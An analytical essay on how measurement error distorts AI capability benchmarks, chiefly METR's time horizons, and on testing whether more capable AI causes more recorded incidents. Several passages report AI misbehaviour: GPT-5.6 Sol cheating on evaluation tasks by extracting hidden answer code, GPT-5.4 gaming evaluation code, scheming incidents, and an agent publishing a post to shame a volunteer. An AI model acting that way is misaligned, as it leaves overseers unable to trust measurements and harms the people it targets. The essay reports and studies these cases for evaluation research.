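If the average task takes 15 minutes, a true horizon of 4 hours is four doublings above the average. With a reliability of 0.9, the fitted horizon is 4/0.9 ≈ 4.4 doublings above it, or almost 5 hours 30 minutes, which is 36% too long.

This result depends on several assumptions:

- The errors are unrelated to a task's true length and to whether the AI system succeeds.
- True lengths and errors both follow a bell curve on the doubling scale, and the errors are equally spread for all tasks.
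- The system's success curve is symmetric on that scale.

A reliability of 0.9 is illustrative, but METR's figures make it plausible. METR finds that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true length, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 doublings. With errors of that size on every task, the reliability would be 0.9 if the true lengths had a standard deviation of 4.5 doublings. The tasks span almost 17 doublings.

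The weakest assumption is that errors are equally spread. A task with four successful human attempts has an error of about 0.6 doublings, but METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. The errors are therefore largest near the horizons of the newest systems, and the 36% figure could be too low for those systems.

METR's own analysis instead uses simulation and extrapolation (SIMEX). METR added extra random error to the task times, refitted the curve on 200 altered datasets at each level of error, and measured how the horizon grew. It then extrapolated back to zero error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The formula above, with the same 15-minute average and reliability of 0.9, gives about 8 hours 10 minutes, a 32% reduction. METR considers its result very uncertain and cannot rule out anything from no reduction to a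 60% reduction.

Some errors also affect all tasks in the same direction. People who attempt METR's tasks don't know the project as well as a regular employee would, so they take longer. Counting only successful attempts has the opposite effect, because it leaves out the people who would have needed more time. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, finds in the post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that allowing for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the recorded times were too long or too short by the typical difference between two people, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

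### Constant errors and drifting errors

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor has no effect on the doubling time. If two systems came out T days apart and have horizons h₁ and h₂,

doubling time = T / log₂(h₂/h₁),

and a common factor cancels from h₂/h₁. In the table of horizons that METR (2026) published in January, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) has a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) has one of 320. These two systems are 273 days apart.

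| Change to the readings | February 2025 | November 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 320 minutes | 113 days |
| Both halved | 30 minutes | 160 minutes | 113 days |
| Later reading lowered by 20% | 60 minutes | 256 minutes | 130 days |
| Later reading halved | 60 minutes | 160 minutes | 193 days |

The last row is close to the doubling time of 196 days that METR found for the whole period since 2019. If the earlier reading is correct, the later one would have to be about double the true value for progress in 2025 to have been no faster than the long-run trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so the halved reading of 160 minutes is just outside it. However, the two systems took many of the same tasks, so some of that uncertainty should cancel in their ratio.

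Drift matters less over longer periods. From GPT-4 in March 2023, which had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, to Opus 4.5, the doubling time is about 151 days. Lowering the Opus 4.5 reading by 20% lengthens the doubling time to only 159 days.

The 20% in these examples is the size of an actual error in METR's estimates. METR's software penalized steep curves, and the resulting flatter curves tended to lower the estimated horizons of weak systems and raise those of strong ones. Removing the penalty in March 2026 reduced the horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on those of earlier systems. Other changes that METR tried also affect the newest systems most.

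| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 or other recent systems | Effect on earlier systems |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting for noisy task times with SIMEX | 36% lower for Opus 4.6 | Little effect before Opus 4.5 |
| Treating all tasks over 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | 10–15% lower | Smaller |
| Using another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower | Generally smaller |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Mostly within 5–10% either way |

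Few tasks in the suite were hard enough to show where Opus 4.6's success rate drops off, so the shape of its success curve depends more on the analyst's assumptions. METR now calls all time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Changing the tasks can also change the trend. METR's January revision expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but the estimated growth rate rose by 26%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, in which case the two doubling times are estimates of different quantities.

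According to the formula for noisy times, random errors in task times stretch the whole scale. With a reliability of 0.9, the number of doublings between any two horizons is overstated by a factor of 1/0.9, so a true doubling time of 120 days is estimated as 108 days. ErnestScribbler found an effect of similar size. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation.

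The same post describes a possible bias that cannot be tested with the public data. METR may have assigned more skilled people to harder tasks. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and horizons would be underestimated by a factor that grows with newer systems. If each true doubling in task length appeared as only 0.9 doublings in the records (an illustrative figure), the published doubling time would be 11% too long.

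### Scoring a system that cheats

METR counts a run as cheating if the system exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It normally treats such runs as failures. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model tested in the same setup. In one task, the system extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

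| Treatment of runs with cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest and lowest readings differ by a factor of at least 24, or 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress.

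These readings work like worst-case bounds. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the system could not have solved the task honestly, which is too strict if it merely took a shortcut it didn't need. Counting it as success assumes that the system could always have solved the task honestly. Leaving the runs out is correct only if the system cheated equally often on tasks it could and could not solve. It also left METR with no data for several long tasks that were important for the estimate. Even the lowest reading could be too high if reviewers missed some of the cheating.

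METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems. This is a sensible way to assess the risk from one system, but a measurement accepted because it fits the trend cannot also be evidence for the trend.

The problem may be getting worse. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports a time horizon for GPT-5.4 of 13 hours with gaming and 5.7 hours without, a factor of 2.3, though it is an AI-generated news article and so a weak source. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, but models that are better at programming are likely to find more of the bugs in a test.

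### Faulty items and prior exposure

Faulty items are common even in carefully made benchmarks. In its January revision, METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definition or human completion time of another 53. Most of these tasks had confusing instructions, flawed scoring or easy ways to cheat.

Suppose a share k of a benchmark's items reject every correct answer. A system that can solve a share s of the items will score (1 − k) × s. If k is constant, it cancels from the ratio of two scores. But it limits the highest score a system can get without cheating to 1 − k, which hides differences between the best systems.

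| True share solved | Odds | Score with 15% faulty items (illustrative) | Odds from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 42.5% | 0.74 |
| 95% | 19 | 80.8% | 4.2 |
| 99% | 99 | 84.2% | 5.3 |

Between the last two rows, the true odds of success rise fivefold, but the measured odds rise by only about a quarter. Any method that converts scores into odds, as time horizons and many composite indices do, would therefore make the strongest systems appear to have almost stopped improving.

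Faulty items can also be evidence of prior exposure. A system that scores 92% on this benchmark must have passed some items that mark every correct answer as wrong. It may have cheated or been trained on the expected answers.

Exposure to benchmark items before testing raises scores. If a system has seen a share c of the items and always gets those right, and can solve a share s of items without having seen them, its score is c + (1 − c) × s. A system that can solve 50% of the items but has seen a fifth of them will score 60%, the same as a system that can solve 60% and has seen none. For the same exposure, weak systems gain more percentage points than strong ones, which would have solved most of the exposed items anyway. But the inflation can still grow over time if newer systems have seen more of the benchmark.

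METR could check for exposure because the instructions and solutions of about 15% of its tasks are public. For most systems, leaving these tasks out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 10%. For Opus 4.6, it lowers the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of this drop comes from five long machine-learning tasks. On one of them, training a small chatbot, Opus 4.6 always succeeded and its predecessor always failed.

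This could be a sign of exposure, but METR notes that Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, that simple checks found no sign the model had memorised them, and that Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of task in general. METR's preferred explanation is that a handful of long tasks can have a large effect on the horizon. Removing the tasks on which a system did best will lower its horizon whether or not it was trained on them. A better test would compare the system's results on these tasks with its results on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty.

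### The test setup

A language model needs a harness to take most of these tests. A harness is software that passes the model the task, gives it tools and manages what it remembers from earlier steps. METR compared two harnesses on the same tasks. GPT-4o had a time horizon of 9.2 minutes with the older harness and 6.0 minutes with the newer one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had horizons of 122 and 164 minutes. The ratio between the two models' horizons therefore rose from 13 to 27, although neither model had changed. Most of these differences are within the confidence intervals, but GPT-4o did significantly better with the older harness when METR compared its scores task by task.

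The effect was much larger for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers could not use.

Both scores can be correct because they measure different things. The lower one is suited to comparing Astra with models tested in the same neutral harness, while the higher one better indicates what Astra can do with software that suits it. A trend line from an older model's score in a neutral harness to a newer model's score in a specialised one would overstate how much the models improved, because some of the gain would come from the harness. This error will grow along with capability if developers put more work into harnesses each year.

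Safety filters can also affect benchmark scores. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a benchmark of professional work in 11 domains on which the best system scores only 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report on the results, lists Claude Opus 5.5 first, Gemini 4 Carbon second with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. Filters had held back Opus 5.5 and Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and Astra comes first when these three domains are excluded.

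This error also tends to grow with capability, because developers have more reason to restrict systems that could do serious damage. A company deciding whether to buy a system may want the score with filters, since its employees will encounter them too, but an analyst estimating what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model needs the score without them.

### Which capability conclusions survive

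GPT-4 has a time horizon of about 4 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 12 hours, which is 180 times as long. If Opus 4.6's horizon were reduced successively by 60% for noise (the largest correction METR considers possible), 40% for public tasks and 35% for the choice of curve, and GPT-4's were raised to its earlier estimate of 5.4 minutes, Opus 4.6's would still be about 20 times as long. The conclusion that AI systems have become much better at software tasks with clear success criteria therefore holds even with these corrections.

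A time horizon measured on one set of tasks doesn't automatically apply to other work. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. This single result can't show whether AI systems are improving at the task, because they may have improved without yet producing anything useful.

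**Rank.** Large differences in rank can be trusted, but the order of the leading systems often can't, because attenuation is greater among systems with similar abilities. In the earlier example, a test error of 5 points gave a reliability of 0.8 among systems whose abilities had a standard deviation of 10. Among the top few systems, that standard deviation might be only 3, which would lower the reliability to 9/34, or 0.26, and most of the differences between their scores would be error. Scoring choices can also change the order. GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly behind Opus 4.6 if cheating counts as failure and far ahead if it counts as success, and the leader on GDPx depends on which domains are included.

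Claims about the level of a time horizon, such as "this system can do 12-hour tasks", are the least secure. Applied one at a time, the corrections in METR's March analysis put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from 5 to 12 hours. The 80% horizon is even more uncertain. METR's alternative curves raise it by up to 100%, but *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published values are about ten times too high. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. That paper describes this as a shift in level, which changes forecasts by at most about a year.

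Time horizons can also be checked against success rates on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By a rough calculation, a logistic curve through each month's two rates crosses 50% at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are far below the 11.3-hour time horizon that METR's strictest scoring gave for GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

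The same calculation gives a doubling time of about five months, reasonably close to METR's results even though the level is so different. At 80% success, however, the horizon barely rises, from 13 minutes to 16. Both values are extrapolated far below the shortest tasks in the data, but they fit Naam's finding in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's real-world 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

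Changes in the mix of tasks may also distort OpenAI's figures. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. The agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involve writing code to run models. If staff moved from an even mix of the two to 80% monitoring tasks, the success rate would rise from 52% to 68% with no improvement in the agents. If staff instead began to delegate harder tasks, the published rise would understate the agents' progress.

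The claim that horizons double every several months, rather than every several years, holds despite all of these errors, but the errors make more precise claims unreliable. METR's January table gives doubling times of 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019, and some of the difference between the first two could come from errors that affect the newest systems most.

Claims that progress is accelerating are even more sensitive to measurement error, because they compare two rates. Suppose a system's measured time horizon rises from 1 hour to 2 in one year and from 2 hours to 8 in the next, so that it doubles once in the first year and twice in the second. If the last reading is 50% too high, the true number of doublings in the second year is about 1.4, and more than half of the apparent acceleration is due to measurement error.

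The strongest current claim of this kind comes from a METR study of Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi summarises the study as finding that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The study measures capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. Zvi acknowledges that the public models alone would also fit a single jump with no other change in pace, and the case for acceleration relies on models that Anthropic has not released. On OpenAI's internal version of the same index, iXBT reports progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. A modest change in the benchmarks or harnesses could explain this 17% increase.

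## Testing the claim that more capable AI causes more incidents

Capability scores and incident counts have both risen steeply since 2023. More capable AI may well cause more incidents, but the shared rise does not establish this. Greater capability can raise the count without any additional harm, and the two could have risen together even if neither affected the other.

### Two published readings of the rising counts

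In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) cite the growth in the AIID's counts from 2023 to 2025. They write that rising incident curves "signal a widening gap between deployment pace and assurance capacity", where assurance means the testing and monitoring that keep systems safe.

The causal premise depends on what the gap between deployment and assurance means. It could mean the amount of deployment that assurance doesn't cover. If deployment triples and assurance covers half of it throughout, this amount also triples, and harm probably grows with it, even though assurance has kept pace. The counts support the premise in this sense as long as the reporting probability, p, did not rise much. The gap could also mean that assurance covers a shrinking share of deployment, in which case each use should have become more dangerous. The counts don't suggest this, since AIID entries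 about generative AI fell by 74% per ChatGPT user over the same years.

Williams and Scurrell also call the counts severe underestimates, but underreporting affects the trend only if the reporting rate p changed. Their better evidence is that fewer than half of organisations monitor the AI systems they use, and that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after deployment. These figures measure assurance directly rather than through incidents, but each comes from a single survey, so they can't show that a gap is widening.

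The other way to read the claim is as a forecast. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) used the OECD monitor's monthly incident counts from January 2018 to October 2024, which rose from about 20 in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024. They extended the series with exponential smoothing, which projects from past values and gives recent ones more weight. In the worst of three scenarios, "unchecked AI adoption" leads to more than 2,500 incidents a month by 2030. In the middle one, regulation slows growth and the count reaches about 1,000. In the best one, strong oversight reduces it below current levels.

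These scenarios assume that adoption causes incidents and regulation prevents them, with p unchanged. Exponential smoothing cannot test this assumption because it uses only past counts. A simulation in the same paper gives a reason to doubt that p would stay unchanged. In it, Cebrian and colleagues find that supervisors who prioritize experts' reports may discourage ordinary users from reporting, so oversight could lower the incident count without preventing any harm.

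The forecast is already hard to check because the OECD changed its monitor's method in November 2024, the month after the data end. According to the trade article *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the monitor added about 330 incidents a month in 2025, roughly 60% below the earlier peak. Nobody has shown how much of the drop is due to the new method. Going from the 435 incidents of early 2026 to 2,500 by the end of 2030 would require growth of a little over 40% a year, which is not absurd given the AIID's growth of about 55%.

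### The joint graph

Capability can affect recorded incidents (R) along three paths, and calendar time affects nearly every variable on them.

```
Capability  →  Harm per use (h)  →  Harm events (H)            →  Recorded incidents (R)
Capability  →  Use (N)           →  Harm events (H)            →  Recorded incidents (R)
Capability  →  Attention         →  Reporting probability (p)  →  Recorded incidents (R)

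Calendar time  →  Capability, Harm per use, Use, Attention
```

Most people mean the first path when they say that capable AI is dangerous. The second path does not require AI to become more dangerous. Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, attributes the surge in incidents to wider deployment and use, and infers that current approaches to preventing harm may be falling short. But if wider use explains the whole surge, those approaches prevent as much harm per use as before.

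On the third path, capability affects only which incidents people hear about. Mengesha and colleagues list novelty and "fashionable domains" among the features that make an incident more likely to enter a database, and the newest models are both novel and fashionable.

The total effect of capability on harm combines the first two paths. The direct effect, with use held constant, is the first path alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a new generation of models triples use, halves harm per use, and raises the probability of reporting by 50%.

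| Quantity | Change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use (h) | × 0.5 | The direct effect |
| Harm events (N × h) | × 1.5 | The total effect |
| Recorded incidents (N × h × p) | × 2.25 | The total effect, inflated by reporting |
| Recorded incidents per use (h × p) | × 0.75 | The direct effect, inflated by reporting |

An analyst who divides incidents by use is therefore estimating the direct effect of capability rather than the total effect. Either per-use figure would give the wrong answer to a regulator who wants to know whether releasing the new models led to more harm.

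Dividing incidents by use doesn't remove differential error in reporting either. If the new models doubled p, the probability that an incident is recorded, and changed nothing else, recorded incidents would double, and so would recorded incidents per use.

Comparing only systems with equal use can introduce a further bias. Suppose systems become popular only if they are capable or aggressively marketed, and the developers who market aggressively are also careless about safety. Careless developers' systems cause 4 incidents per million uses and other systems cause 1, regardless of capability. All the less capable systems that become popular then come from careless developers. If only half of the capable ones do, they average 2.5 incidents per million uses, and capability will seem to reduce incidents by more than a third.

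The sign of the first path may also differ by type of harm. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker, which uses a language model to sort AIID entries, the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the shares involving fraud and intentional harm rose. The shares would move this way if better models make fewer mistakes and are more useful to criminals, but also if failures merely grew more slowly than fraud. Suppose failures fell from 100 to 60 and misuse rose from 50 to 130. Total incidents would rise by 27%, even though failures fell by 40% and misuse rose by 160%.

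Laboratory experiments can isolate part of the first path because they give every model the same tasks and record every failure. *The Hot Mess of AI* found that larger, more capable models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings, meaning that their failures were less predictable, but the effect varied by task and experiment. Models also became more incoherent the longer they reasoned and acted. If people give better models longer tasks, failures could become more common in practice even if the new model is better at every task the old one attempted. Comparing models on fixed tasks would miss this increase, and holding the amount of use fixed would also leave out the harm from additional use.

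### Why two rising series prove little

Suppose an analyst regresses yearly incident counts on yearly capability scores over 12 years. The estimate is 8 times its standard error (t = 8) with 10 degrees of freedom, which gives a robustness value of 0.88. The estimate looks safe from confounding, since hardly any variable in social science explains 88% of the remaining variation in both the supposed cause and the outcome.

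A shared time trend can easily account for the association between capability and incidents. Suppose both series rise along straight lines, with unrelated random deviations, and the year alone explains 93% of the variation in each. Their correlation will then be about 0.93, although neither affects the other, and with 12 values that correlation gives a t-statistic of 8. Because the trend explains 93% of the variation in capability, it needs to explain only 48% of the variation in incidents that capability leaves unexplained, rather than 88% of each.

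Time is a proxy for everything else that grew, such as investment, the number of journalists who cover AI, and the number of people who know that incident databases exist.

More frequent data would make the result look stronger without making it less sensitive to confounding. With 144 monthly values and the same correlation, t would be about 30, but the robustness value would still be 0.88. Unrelated series can also appear related without following straight-line trends. If each year's value is last year's plus a random change, two unrelated series will often drift in the same direction for years, and a test that treats the years as independent will often indicate a relationship.

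The analyst can add the year to the regression, which then compares how incidents and capability deviate from their trends. In the example, these deviations make up only 7% of the variation in each series, and much of that is probably measurement error.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

There seems to be no published study that regresses AI incident counts on capability scores, let alone one that also controls for the base model or for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system. Sidhu and colleagues call the analysis of AI incidents nascent.

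The simplest improvement on comparing two rising series is to check whether incidents grow faster in years when capability grows faster. The AIID's counts are hardly suited to this test because they grew at almost the same rate in 2024 (56%) and 2025 (55%), leaving little variation to compare with capability growth. METR's time horizons grew faster after 2024 than over the whole period since 2019, so one could argue that capability growth sped up and incident growth did not, but the effect may take a year or more to appear, and editors are still adding incidents from both years.

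Using a comparison group removes the effect of anything that multiplies incident counts equally in both groups, including a general rise in attention. Suppose a much better coding model appears, and incidents with coding assistants rise from 40 in the year before to 90 in the year after. Over the same period, incidents with medical imaging software, which the model doesn't affect, rise from 30 to 45. The first group grew by a factor of 2.25 and the second by 1.5, so the estimated effect of the release is a factor of 2.25/1.5 = 1.5.

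This difference-in-differences design assumes that the two groups would have grown by the same factor without the release. If the release made journalists 50% more likely to report failures of coding assistants, that change alone would account for the whole estimate. The counts are also small, so even if chance were the only source of error, the 95% interval would run from 0.8 to 2.7.

Without a comparison group, the analyst has to assume how the series would have continued. Cebrian and colleagues do this with jailbreak prompts, which users write to get around a chatbot's safeguards. An update to ChatGPT in June 2023 made such prompts less effective. They compare the decrease in prompts that followed with a projection in which the prompts kept multiplying, and use the difference to illustrate what intervention can achieve. The decrease is evidence of an effect, but the estimated size of that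 effect depends on the projection. Prompts aimed at another company's chatbot could have served as a comparison, provided that users didn't switch to that chatbot after the update.

### Comparing domains and systems

New models reach different kinds of work at different times, so an analyst can also check whether incidents follow their arrival. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, identified 286 workplace incidents among the AIID's 1,256. They sorted the AI systems involved by traits such as "fast" (quick automatic decisions without explanations) and "imaginative". Fast systems became less common as a cause of incidents over the years, while imaginative systems became more common after 2022. In the legal sector, the imaginative systems were mostly tools that invented court cases.

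The increase coincides with the arrival of generative AI, which the paper calls the likely cause. It is hard to think of another reason why invented citations would suddenly appear in court filings. But the trend doesn't show how much of the increase comes from wider use of AI and how much from closer attention, since judges and reporters began looking for invented cases after the first ones became famous.

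De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also tried to identify the causes of individual incidents. They asked a language model whether each incident would still have happened if the system had had the opposite trait, and two researchers mostly agreed with its answers. This avoids the problem of relying on trends, but it can only explain incidents in the database. It can't show whether a trait makes incidents more frequent, because that requires knowing how often systems with the trait caused no incidents.

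Comparing individual systems could provide many more data points than comparing years. Each system would contribute its capability score and its number of incidents in, say, the first 12 months after release, so that older systems would not have had more time to accumulate incidents. However, Booth reports that more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Atherton told Booth that when scams circulate on Facebook, the reports name Meta but not the tool that produced the scam. Harm from malicious use is therefore the hardest kind to assign to a system, and it is also the kind that greater capability is most likely to affect.

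Rich companies can afford both more capable models and more publicity. Controlling for training compute removes part of this confounding, but it also removes much of the real variation in ability. If a score has a reliability of 0.8 and compute explains 70% of the variance in ability, the reliability among systems with equal compute is only 0.55, and the estimated effect shrinks accordingly.

Comparing systems built from the same base model removes more confounding, because the systems share most of their training data. But developers usually add safeguards in the same later stage of training that makes a model more capable, so the analyst would measure the combined effect of the safeguards and the added capability.

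Staggered releases would probably be more informative. If a company releases a model in one country six months before another, people in both countries read the same international news about it, but only those in the first can easily use it. A difference in incidents between the two countries would then be mostly due to use of the model. This assumes that the company didn't base the order of release on expected risk, and that local journalists in both countries are equally likely to report an incident. The comparison would also miss harms that cross borders, as many scams do.

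### Incident types as a gauge of attention

If new models cannot affect some type of incident, a rise in reports of that type must come from something else, most likely attention. Such a type can serve as a negative control outcome. When the harm behind it is stable and attention affects all types equally,

true growth in the type of interest = its recorded growth / recorded growth in the control type.

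The closest published use of a gauge for attention is a study of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers did not intend. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and transcripts of such behaviour and found 698 distinct incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. In one, an AI agent published a blog post to shame a volunteer who had rejected its code.

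| Measure | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that might describe scheming | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | Not given here | Not given here | 1.3-fold |

Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves almost a threefold rise, so growth in talk about scheming doesn't explain the whole increase. But neither gauge measures how much people used AI agents, and a tripling of use in those months would be enough to explain the rest. Reporting may also have improved. The share of these posts with credible evidence rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, and users who had seen earlier examples may have learned what to photograph. On the other hand, new incidents prompt discussion, so dividing by the number of posts may remove part of a real increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues show fairly convincingly that recorded incidents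 grew faster than discussion, but their comparison does not isolate capability as the reason.

Richards and colleagues advise against using the number of news reports attached to an AIID incident to gauge how much attention the incident received, because it includes only the reports that people submitted.

Booth's breakdown of AIID reports, published in *TIME* magazine, includes incident types that can serve as controls for rising attention. Reports of malicious use rose eightfold from 2022, while reports of misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. If a general rise in attention explained the growth in 2025, reports of those two types should have risen too. Discrimination is the better control because many of the cases involve older technology such as facial recognition, whereas generative AI makes misinformation easier to produce.

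Booth doesn't give the change in discrimination reports since 2022. If those reports doubled by 2025, the corrected growth in malicious use is fourfold. If they stayed the same, it is eightfold, and if they halved, it is sixteenfold. These figures don't adjust for growth in AI use, so even the highest is compatible with a constant risk per use.

The calculation is only suggestive, mainly because press attention moves between topics. If editors moved reporters from algorithmic bias to deepfakes, dividing by discrimination reports would enlarge the error instead of removing it. Attention may also have little effect on the number of discrimination reports. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 AIID incidents from May to November 2025, of which 81 were misuse, 36 unreliable outputs and 7 supply-chain problems. That leaves at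 most 9 cases of bias. The paper suggests that companies often keep such failures internal, and the press cannot report failures that nobody outside the company knows about.

The labels are also doubtful. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the tool used for the breakdown, lists false or misleading information among the types whose share has clearly risen year on year since 2022. But the total grew in 2025, so the drop in misinformation reports that Booth describes would mean their share fell. The two statements may come from different versions of the data or the classifier. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers checked the classification of only 10 incidents, so for most categories changing a single label moved the measured agreement by 10 percentage points.

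Small counts and an incomplete year could explain the fall in 2025 even if the underlying rate of incidents did not change. The AI Incident Database's page on this classification lists 109 misinformation incidents across all years. If the yearly count fell from 40 to 30, for example, the 95% interval for the change would run from a 53% fall to a 20% rise. Booth's totals for 2025 cover only January to October. If the breakdown by type also ends in October, a type of incident with a constant monthly rate would appear to fall by 17%.

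A better control would be a type of incident involving systems that new models haven't replaced, in a field where the press covers failures steadily. For example, the OECD's monitor lists a lawsuit over delays and faults in the EU's biometric border system, and no new language model can have caused those problems. Self-driving car crashes would be better still, because an analyst could compare the AIID with federal crash reports and measure the change in reporting directly. However, journalists' interest in chatbots may have changed at a different rate from their interest in self-driving cars.

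## Combining several errors and reporting the result

A finding can pass a separate test for each possible error and still be wrong, because errors occur together. In AIUC's comparison, for example, incidents per unit of use fell to 0.196 times their 2023 level. A 5.1-fold error in either reporting or measured use would explain that fall, but so would 2.3-fold errors in both, or three errors of 1.7-fold each.

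*Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* describes an association between coffee drinking and cancer that held up under a range of assumptions about selection bias, but nobody managed to replicate it. One possible explanation is that several biases had affected the data at once.

### How much several biases can explain together

The multi-bias E-value extends the E-value from a single unmeasured common cause to several biases. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele, 2020) shows that the worst-case factors for confounding, selection and misclassification multiply. The multi-bias E-value is the strength that every bias parameter must reach, if all are equal, to explain the whole association.

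For the illustrative threefold risk from automation, the ordinary E-value is 5.45. If harm from highly automated deployments may also be more likely to be recorded, the multi-bias E-value is 2.15. If the deployments in the data may also be an unrepresentative selection, it is 1.71. Smith and colleagues concede that the biases are unlikely to be exactly equal in strength, and suggest using the multi-bias E-value mainly to compare biases when planning a study.

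When each bias is estimated separately, the combined biases may or may not be large enough to explain a finding. In one example, children who had been infected with HIV in the womb had 6.75 times the risk of being severely underweight for their length. Plausible confounding and selection could together inflate this by a factor of at most 2.27, which still leaves a ratio of about 3. In another example, mothers who took vitamins had children with about half the usual risk of leukaemia (a ratio of 0.51, with an interval of 0.30 to 0.89). Plausible confounding alone moves the upper end of the interval only to 0.98, but adding errors in mothers' recall moves it to 1.56 and the ratio itself to 0.89.

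*Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* tests correcting biases one at a time on simulated data about breastfeeding and asthma, in which the true risk ratio is 0.51. Without any correction, the average estimate is about 0.73. Four of the five single-bias corrections give 0.71 to 0.76. The fifth, which corrects only the asthma diagnoses, gives about 13, so breastfeeding would appear to multiply the risk of asthma by 13. Correcting all the biases together gives 0.50.

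These failures are probably larger than they should be, because the simulation seems to contain far more measurement error than its designers intended. The designers assume that parents report 83% of asthma cases and correctly report no asthma for 90% of the other children. The odds that a parent reports asthma should then be about 44 times as high if the child has it. The paper gives 0.54, which comes from multiplying the two odds instead of dividing one by the other. If the simulation used that value, parents were less likely to report asthma in children who had it than in children who didn't. This mistake affects the size of the failures but not the general point. In the real data on breastfeeding, the joint and separate corrections gave similar results.

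### A grid of parameter values

The simplest joint analysis is a table with one error along each side. The corrected value of AIUC's ratio is 0.196 divided by the change in reporting and multiplied by the factor by which measured use outgrew actual use. The assumed errors below are illustrative.

| Reporting in 2025, relative to 2023 | Measured use grew half as much as actual use | Measured use grew as much | Measured use grew twice as much |
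|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Halved | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Fell to a quarter | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.57 |

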